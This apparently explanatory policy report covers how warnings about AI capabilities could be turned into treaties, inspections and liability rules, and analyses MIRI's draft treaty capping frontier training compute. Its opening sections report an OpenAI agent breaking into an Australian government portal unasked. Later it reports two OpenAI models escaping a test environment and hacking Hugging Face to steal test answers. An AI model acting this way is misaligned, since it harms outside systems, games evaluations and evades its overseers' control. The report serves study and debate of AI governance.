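# Treaty drafting, inspector training and liability rules for acting on AI capability warnings

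## From a warning to an enforceable response

A capability warning is evidence that AI systems have, or will soon have, a dangerous ability. It can come from a test, an incident or a forecast. For several years, researchers, companies and governments have argued about what should be in place before such evidence arrives. Some want a treaty, some want inspectors or auditors, some want clearer rules on who pays for harm, and others think it is too early for any of these. The argument is mostly about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Between April and November 2026, there was at least one concrete warning of each kind, from a test, an incident and a forecast.

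### Three kinds of warning

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), its staff had used the model over the preceding weeks to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering. One, in an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could repair their software before comparable models spread. A warning of this kind can come before any harm occurs, but here the developer ran the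 tests, chose what to publish and decided to restrict access.

One incident shows this ability in use outside the laboratory. On June 18 (the early morning of June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for data on Australian health spending. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, in response to a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), drawing on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent took no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as "not particularly sensitive". He was alarmed that nobody had asked the agent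 to break in, and called the episode "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards", as reported in Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

A forecast concerns abilities that systems do not yet have. The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the point where that curve crosses 50 percent. In January METR (2026) still gave the horizon's doubling time for 2019 to 2025 as about seven months. On November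 20 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

The difference matters to anyone drafting a law. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by about 10. If the faster trend held and a parliament took two years to pass a statute, models' horizons would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

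Analysts disagree about how far to trust such a forecast. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that is a little over four months of progress, so even if the horizons are overstated, a slow legislature would gain little time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

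Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more damaging objection, that METR's tasks do not resemble actual work. Re-analyzing the same tasks cannot answer it. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally and found the extrapolated horizons 33 and 41 times too long at 80 percent reliability. METR itself cautions that its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much "cleaner" than ordinary work.

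Writers on AI policy also use a narrower term, "warning shot", for an event that makes an extreme future risk clear to policymakers but is not itself a global catastrophe. In other fields, warnings have sometimes led states to act quickly, as with ozone depletion in the 1980s, but often they have not.

### What a warning cannot do

None of these warnings obliged anyone to act. Anthropic's managers chose to hold back Mythos Preview, and their choice did not bind a rival with a similar model. Agreement among experts does not oblige companies to act either. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to stop work when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause in that case. The proposal was needed because no one was responsible for making companies pause.

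Someone must have the authority, under a statute or a treaty, to order a response. At the time of the Medicare breach, Australian law did not require OpenAI to report promptly, and months later it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12. It emailed the government on September 10, using an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator with power to fine frontier companies and a rule requiring rapid notice of such incidents. The government intends to legislate in 2027. A national statute of this sort can reach any company that wants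 to operate in Australia, but states need a treaty to limit what a company trains in another country for customers elsewhere.

An inspectorate must also be able to check that the response happened. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of its own past agent runs, and ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until the company briefed officials on September 22. If the Australian government had ordered OpenAI to retire the agent, it would have had to take the company's word that the agent had been retired.

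The government also paid to close the portal, move the data and set up a taskforce. Unless a liability rule shifts such costs to the developer, they stay with whoever paid them, in this case Australian taxpayers.

Governments can act on a warning without purpose-built institutions. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls and direct pressure to hold up American models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported these events and wrote that the administration acted "with few rules or transparency". An executive with broad powers can evidently act fast, but acting in a way that companies can predict, or that other governments have reason to copy, is much harder.

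### How states make a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, concluded in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets the rules for making treaties. The United States has signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as customary law. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, so companies are never parties. A state that promises to limit AI training must use existing domestic law or pass new law to make its developers comply.

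A treaty begins with a mandate, which is an agreement by the United Nations General Assembly, a standing conference or a pair of governments to open talks on a stated subject. The Convention has no rules for this stage, but the mandate matters because delegates can refuse to discuss anything outside it. In the negotiation that follows, each delegate needs a document called "full powers" to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers do not need one because their office gives them that authority.

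When the text is ready, the negotiators adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. By default, the Convention requires all participating states to consent to adoption. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences prefer to work by consensus, which gives every participant something close to a veto.

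By signing a treaty, a state usually signals only that it intends to join. From then on, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not ratify. The state gives its final consent by ratifying, normally after approval at home. In the United States, a president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and it can fail there after years of talks.

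A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force, and the drafters choose the condition for that. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 ban on chemical arms, required 65 ratifications and then a wait of 180 days. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. If the drafters set no condition, every negotiating state must consent to be bound before the treaty takes effect. The choice is awkward for an AI treaty because requiring only a few ratifications lets it take effect early, but perhaps without the countries where frontier developers work, and a treaty creates no duties for states that don't join. Requiring those countries to ratify lets any one of them block the treaty.

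Amending a treaty takes longer than most newcomers expect. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so the old and new versions can be in force at the same time. To get around this, drafters commonly either put technical detail in annexes with a simpler amendment procedure or write a framework convention, which sets aims and procedures and leaves detailed duties to later protocols.

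A party's right to withdraw also depends on the treaty's text. Arms control treaties often let a party leave at a few months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Under the Convention, a party to a treaty with no such clause may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. It must then give twelve months' notice.

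### Evaluators, auditors and inspectors

People who check AI developers go by several names, and authors often swap them. The difference that matters is where their access comes from.

Evaluators depend on the developer's consent for access. In October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw a good deal of confidential material, and in return Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed a majority of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Outsiders can therefore read METR's main conclusions but cannot retrace most of the reasoning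 behind them. Since September, Anthropic's chief executive has committed the company to hosting evaluators with continuing, employee-like access (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), but such access still requires a company's consent.

An auditor is an independent private assessor who examines a developer against a standard and reports the result. The auditor gets access through a contract. A statute may also require the developer to hire an auditor and hand over the necessary records, as company law does for financial audits. Even then, the developer can generally choose the firm and pay its fees.

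An inspector has a legal right, under a treaty or statute, to enter a site or examine records without the developer's consent, and refusal is itself a breach. No international agreement yet gives anyone this right over frontier developers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes such an agreement between the United States and China, with each country's inspectors working inside the other's leading laboratories. The article calls these people both "auditors" and "inspectors", but they would be inspectors because their access would rest on an agreement between states.

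### Negligence, strict liability and causation

Liability rules determine who bears a loss after harm happens, and they may change behaviour beforehand if a company expects to pay. Suppose a quarry blasts rock near a village and a crack opens in a neighbour's wall.

Under negligence, the neighbour must prove that the quarry failed to take reasonable care, for example because its crew used a larger charge than the rock required or skipped the usual vibration survey. If the crew did everything a careful operator would do, the neighbour pays for the wall. Under strict liability, the quarry pays even if its crew made no mistake. American courts commonly apply this rule to blasting because some danger remains however careful the operator is. Both rules give the quarry a reason to blast carefully, but strict liability also gives it a reason to consider blasting less often or farther from the village.

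The neighbour has to prove causation under either rule. The basic test is whether the wall would have cracked without the blast, and an old house on soft ground may have been cracking for years. Courts also ask whether the link between the blast and the damage is close enough to make liability fair. If a thief steals the quarry's explosives and blows up a shop, the damage would not have happened without the quarry, yet a judge may well hold the thief alone responsible. The judge might decide differently if the quarry had left the explosives unlocked in an area where burglary was common. Developers whose models help a criminal are in a somewhat similar position to the quarry.

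Both rules also assume that the defendant can pay. Suppose the quarry is worth $1 million and a blast brings down a dam, causing $50 million of damage. A court may award the whole sum, but the victims will collect only about $1 million. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Because the quarry's owners know they can lose only $1 million, they have too little reason to guard against the larger disaster.

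### The July 2026 statement

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They worried mainly that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks", but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (both quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

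They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to pause later. Competition explains much of the caution. A company that slows alone loses its place to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where a player who cooperates alone does badly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development.

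The timing was partly due to an incident more serious than the Medicare breach, which was not yet public. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. The incident was a warning shot at least for Amodei, who later argued that a more capable group of agents, as badly misaligned as these, could have caused catastrophic damage. By August 4 the petition had more than 1,300 signatories, and Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman, backed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI".

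The employees did not specify which tools to build or in what order, and there are five competing positions on this. The most demanding is a treaty that halts or caps frontier training. A second is that states should sign a modest treaty soon and tighten it as evidence comes in. A third is to start with national rules and independent auditors. Some lawyers and economists would rely mainly on liability, so that developers pay for the risks they create. The fifth position is that voluntary commitments are enough for now and binding rules should wait until the dangers are better understood.

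People who hold these positions disagree about how strong a warning must be to justify binding limits, and whether a country gains anything by acting before its rivals. They also disagree about whether today's methods could detect cheating, and whether a legal definition written this year will still fit the models of two years from now. The case for liability depends on whether the prospect of a lawsuit changes what a developer does before anyone is hurt.

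## The case for a treaty that halts or caps frontier training

The strictest response to capability warnings comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group. Its researchers want states to forbid artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. They also think the ban should be drafted before governments want it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains such a draft in fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each.

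### Why draft a ban that no government has asked for

MIRI's premise is that superintelligence built with present methods would probably be a disaster for everyone, including the country that built it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says that "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". An automated training process sets the billions of numerical weights that determine a modern model's behaviour. Nobody can tell from the weights what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, or adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Current models sometimes lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

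Scher and colleagues have a second argument for readers who think the danger is smaller. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This is a good reason for drastic action, but whether a halt is the right action also depends on whether it would hold and what people would give up for it. Scher and colleagues list drawbacks that include useful AI that would go unbuilt, the loss of the American lead, and the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors.

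Waiting for clearer evidence is risky because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Delay would also make a treaty harder to enforce. If no dangerous model exists yet, inspectors only have to check that nobody is training one. Once one exists, they must also monitor inference (the everyday running of finished models), which is much more intrusive. Delay would also give chips more time to spread around the world and states more time to build secret data centres.

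This part of the case is weaker now than it was in 2025. In August of that year, the treaty's drafters judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for running them to advance the creation of superintelligence. By November 2026, METR was reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had warned about AI speeding up AI research. If running today's models already contributes much to that research, the treaty needs the intrusive controls its drafters hoped to avoid. The draft also leaves people mostly free to use existing models. Had it taken effect after Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, it would have prevented the training of a successor, but people could still have used Mythos Preview to find software flaws.

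MIRI concedes that the political will is missing but says this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't". A near miss could change minds quickly, and governments would then have little time to draft a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. A ready text would show negotiators early what they have to settle, though they would still have to bargain over their interests, which takes up much of such a negotiation.

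MIRI expects that states would work up to the full agreement in stages. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts tracking its own chips. They then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they negotiate binding limits on training and jointly test ways to verify them.

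### Parties and governing bodies

Scher and colleagues cite a historical precedent for nearly every article, but they caution that a precedent shows only that states can agree to a measure, not that the measure will work. Scher also notes differences that weaken the analogies. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. The annual market for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was worth about $10 billion when states banned them, while Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had a stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025. An annual market and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to support his point that more money is at stake in AI.

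Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and not to let anyone in its territory do so. The drafters modeled its form on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. They go further than the NPT by requiring parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against development in countries outside the agreement. They cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology before anyone deploys it.

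Under the definitions in Article II, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An accuser therefore has to prove only how large a training run was, which is much easier than proving what its owners intended.

Article III puts the United States and China in charge. The treaty's drafters estimated in 2025 that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without restraining others, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Both therefore have to join and bring in other countries. They are the first members of an Executive Council, which can act only if all its members agree. Under it, the staff of the Coalition Technical Body track chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to technical rules. The drafters compare the council to the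 board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but the similarity is loose because that board has 35 members and can decide by vote. A closer precedent, which they also cite, is the American-Soviet missile treaties in which each side checked the other.

Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could not easily sign the treaty alongside China. Taiwan is also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for the AI treaty.

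### Limits on training

Article IV contains the cap itself. It uses compute thresholds, legal limits stated as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission and file no report.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they need approval in advance and accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that predates the agreement, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP.

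The ban would immediately constrain training at scales developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took more than 10²⁵. The proposal limits computing as a substitute for its preferred option, limiting what models can do, because computing can be measured and no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. It cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so far below existing fleets that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

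Scher and colleagues call all these figures best guesses. They expect that a real agreement would probably put such numbers in subsidiary documents. Under the NPT, for example, each state settled the details of inspection separately with the IAEA. They kept the numbers in the main text only to make the draft feel concrete. Any fixed limit will need revising because better algorithms steadily make it less effective. The draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

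### Finding and watching the chips

Enforcing a limit on training depends on how well the parties know where the chips are. Article V covers any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Within 120 days, each party must gather all such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them, which it then updates at least every 90 days. Companies still own their chips and can keep using them, remotely if necessary. The paper cites the Washington treaty's ship inventories and START I's exchange of data on weapon sites as precedents.

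The 120-day deadline looks optimistic even by the paper's own timeline. Its appendix expects authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. Satellites and electricity records reveal the largest clusters, since one H100 draws about as much power as an average American home, but small clusters leave few such traces. The paper also estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and that 1,000 of those in one building could pass the 10²⁴ limit in twelve days.

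New chips are easier to track because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Article VI puts monitors at the factories and creates a presumption against selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The precedents are the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which for thirteen years let inspectors check vehicles leaving former missile plants, and the Western embargo on technology for the Communist bloc. Access to chips also gives states a reason to join, though this incentive will weaken for China as its own chip industry grows.

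Under Article VII, parties accept continuous checks on what declared chips are doing. The methods include in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and rerunning a sample of the owner's declared work elsewhere to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates, but chips that run a finished model exchange very little, so low bandwidth severely slows training while still allowing finished models to run. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

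The proposal calls for people on site because a state that owns the chips could probably defeat today's remote monitoring. A separate proposal, whole-lab inspection, would send inspectors into the AI companies. For continuous monitoring, the first proposal cites the IAEA, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, and START I, under which each side shared the data its missiles transmitted in test flights. Scher admits that much of the technology for checking AI work is at an early stage.

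### Restrictions on research

Article VIII is the most contentious of the peacetime rules. It restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. It does not restrict work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. The technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which it reviews, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

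The drafters think a cap on computing also needs limits on research. By the estimate they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody has to report anything below that level. A cap alone would therefore stop working in about that time. Occasional leaps are worse because they come without warning. According to one estimate cited in support, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

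Most of the precedents here come from outside arms control. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. Article IX provides for interviews with researchers and embedded auditors in some organisations to verify the restrictions. It also lets the technical body monitor where people with relevant skills work, a measure modelled on the International Science and Technology Center, which was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

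### Inspection, enforcement and exit

Article X allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country must open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must first approve the visit by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it. The draft relies instead on each power's spies, on a rule that the technical body passes everything it learns to both governments, and on whistleblowers, to whom parties must offer asylum.

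A party accused of a breach has five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the party to give up hardware. Article XII also lets any party take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. The cited precedents include the UN Security Council's powers, the Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

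A party may withdraw under Article XV on the usual arms control grounds, but it must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must surrender or disable its covered chips and chipmaking equipment. The authors found no historical parallel for this duty. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply, and would face Article XII if it refused.

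Ordinary members may dislike Article XIV more, because it lets the Executive Council amend the agreement for everyone by consensus among the Council's own members. A country such as France or India would be joining an agreement that the United States and China could rewrite without its vote.

### One training run, from declaration to ban

Suppose a company in a member state owns 2,000 H100s and wants to train a new general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the authors' assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the cluster performs 2 × 10¹⁸. The run takes

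5 × 10²³ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸ per second) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days.

The company must first declare its cluster, which is 125 times the largest size the agreement exempts. Its government then records the chips' location, number, type, serial numbers and interconnections in the register. Authorities are expected to find clusters of this size within ten days. The chips can probably stay where they are, because the plan is to move only clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips.

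The planned run falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so the government must report it to the technical body before training starts. The report includes all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and both must consent in writing. During training, the technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if it finds something worrying.

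If the 5 × 10²³ FLOP run starts on Monday morning, it ends on Thursday. If the company left it running, it would cross the 10²⁴ FLOP limit early on Sunday. Monthly inspections could easily miss the difference, so the draft asks for continuous monitoring. If the company had wanted to spend the same amount of compute on improving a model from before the agreement, the inspectors would have had to refuse, because the limit for that is 10²³ FLOP, which this cluster would reach in 14 hours.

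The company might try to cheat by scattering its chips in groups of 16. Article V forbids splitting a cluster to escape the rules, but this would be difficult to enforce. The time required is a bigger obstacle, since one group of 16 working alone would need about a year for the run. To go faster, the groups would have to work together over ordinary internet links, and Article VIII restricts research into that kind of training.

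### Two other drafts

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier text from the same circle, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a much shorter treaty with the same headline number.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It | Miotti |
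|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | United States and China, each with a veto | 15-seat council, mostly by majority | Yearly conference; parties negotiate an agency later |
| Ban on training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP, including possession and use |
| Middle band | From 10²²; both powers' inspectors must approve | From 10²²; 30 days' silence counts as approval | From 10²¹; national safety rules apply |
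| Challenge inspections | Council consensus | Council majority | Parties negotiate a protocol later |
| Notice to withdraw | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The book's draft sets up a new International Superintelligence Agency, with five council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. No single country could stop an inspection under this draft. But Washington and Beijing would have to accept that other countries can outvote them on what they would treat as a national security matter, which is a lot to ask. The November 2025 text gives up some rigour for a better chance that the two will sign. Its research rules are also narrower than those in the book's draft, which restricts any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

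Miotti's treaty would have entered into force 60 days after any two states ratified it, even if neither had a frontier developer. It would also have banned owning and using systems above its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. In 2023 that would have meant withdrawing GPT-4 from its users, which the later drafts would not do. Miotti expected states to lower the limit as algorithms improved. The MIRI draft kept it at 10²⁴, although if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025 could do roughly what took 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023.

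The two MIRI texts also differ on smaller first steps. The book's annotators advise against them because they think the situation is already out of control and may not become clearer in time. Scher and colleagues include a staged path but call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it.

### Can anyone police research?

Ideas are much harder to track than chips, which are physical objects that few factories can make. Scher has described verifying the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

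The drafters' answer is that few people do this work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. States could interview many of them. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would by itself stop much of the research, and any member of a large secret project could expose it.

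This is a fairly convincing answer for the kind of research that big companies do now. It is weaker, as the paper acknowledges, for a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary hardware. Counting people will also become less useful to inspectors as AI systems take over more of the research. A small team with many capable agents may do work that once needed hundreds of engineers, leaving inspectors with few people to interview. They would then have to look at what the agents are doing, which brings back the problem of monitoring inference.

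### Would enforcement mean war?

Article XII covers countries that never joined and countries that have left. Its drafters argue that states would consider force even without an explicit rule if they believed a rival was about to build superintelligence. Such a rule might deter the rival, and it also limits how force is used. Force must be a last resort, and the attacker must publicly state its purpose and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex or permanently occupy territory. Parties promise not to retaliate against actions that stay within these limits.

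A country outside the agreement has made no such promise. The draft also invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training a model qualifies. A party can strike without the council's prior approval, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Since the council acts only by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

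The paper's examples suggest where force is likely. Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and stronger states bombed them. North Korea left the NPT and tested a bomb, and other states responded with sanctions, which did not stop it. An attack on data centres in the United States or China would risk nuclear war, so the threat in Article XII is most credible against the countries least likely to build superintelligence first. Between the United States and China, the agreement would depend on early detection and on each side's belief that superintelligence would kill its builders too. If one government stopped believing that, it would not comply with the remaining articles for long.

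### Could the regulator be captured?

A treaty may also fail because the officials who enforce it come to serve the companies or politicians they should restrain. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, faces this risk because it would rely on national regulators to enforce a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI systems. These regulators, which the plan says should be independent of politics, would license large models and shut down illegal training.

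Such independence is hard to find in China, where regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party and local officials have strong reasons to protect companies that bring growth. During the campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A province with a prized AI company could mislead safety inspectors in similar ways. Regulators in other countries also face pressure from industry.

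The MIRI agreement depends less on honest national regulators because it has rival states inspect each other. An American inspector's career does not depend on officials in the Chinese province where the data centre is located. China already accepts something similar in civil nuclear power, where the IAEA inspects alongside Chinese agencies that answer to party-led ministries. The protection is weaker for research, since under Article IX a domestic agency maintains contact with researchers and punishes violations, and foreign interviewers may have to work with the home state's officials present.

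Rivalry between the United States and China is also no protection if the two governments come to want the same thing. They appoint and can dismiss the head of the technical body, and together they can raise the training limits. They would also hold registers of the world's AI chips and of many of its AI researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers, and suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it.

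## The case for a modest treaty that tightens later

No government has offered to sign a treaty like MIRI's. People who favour a modest treaty expect this to stay true for some time, and think a limited treaty with many members would do more good than a strict one with none. They want states to agree now to light obligations, such as common tests and prompt reporting of serious incidents, and to include in the same treaty a procedure for adding stricter duties later.

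Membership in a treaty is useful even when the duties are light. The parties meet regularly, employ staff to collect reports, and have already settled who may join and how they vote. When a serious warning arrives, they can debate one new rule instead of all these questions at once. MIRI's researchers also want to save time in a crisis, but they would do it with a finished draft that no one has signed yet.

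Some researchers think even a modest treaty is out of reach for now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and finds several that rely instead on "soft law" (standards, codes of conduct and declarations that a state can ignore without breaking international law). Supporters of these proposals cite great-power rivalry and slow ratification. Many expect soft law to prepare the way for a treaty, so they disagree with treaty advocates largely about timing.

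### Two ways to build in tightening

The usual example of a framework convention is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, in force since 1994. Its members agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere and set up a regular conference with the power to adopt protocols. They accepted no binding national limits on emissions until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits only for the richer countries that ratified it.

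The legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos recommend this design for AI. According to Scholefield and colleagues, they favor it because one convention can cover safety, research and benefit sharing, with firm duties where states agree and the technology is well understood, and loose ones elsewhere. They also recognize that such a text could be too vague to matter, so they would list the future protocols in the convention itself, with dates for negotiating each, and set up a body to verify compliance from the start. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others have already named nine possible protocols for an AI convention.

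In a conditional treaty, the strict duties are in the text from the start but apply only once a stated risk threshold is crossed. Suppose tests show that a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Under a framework convention, the parties would open talks on a protocol, and each would then have to ratify it. An American president would again need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Under a conditional treaty, the parties would already have agreed to halt such a model, and that duty would apply as soon as the model was found to have crossed the threshold.

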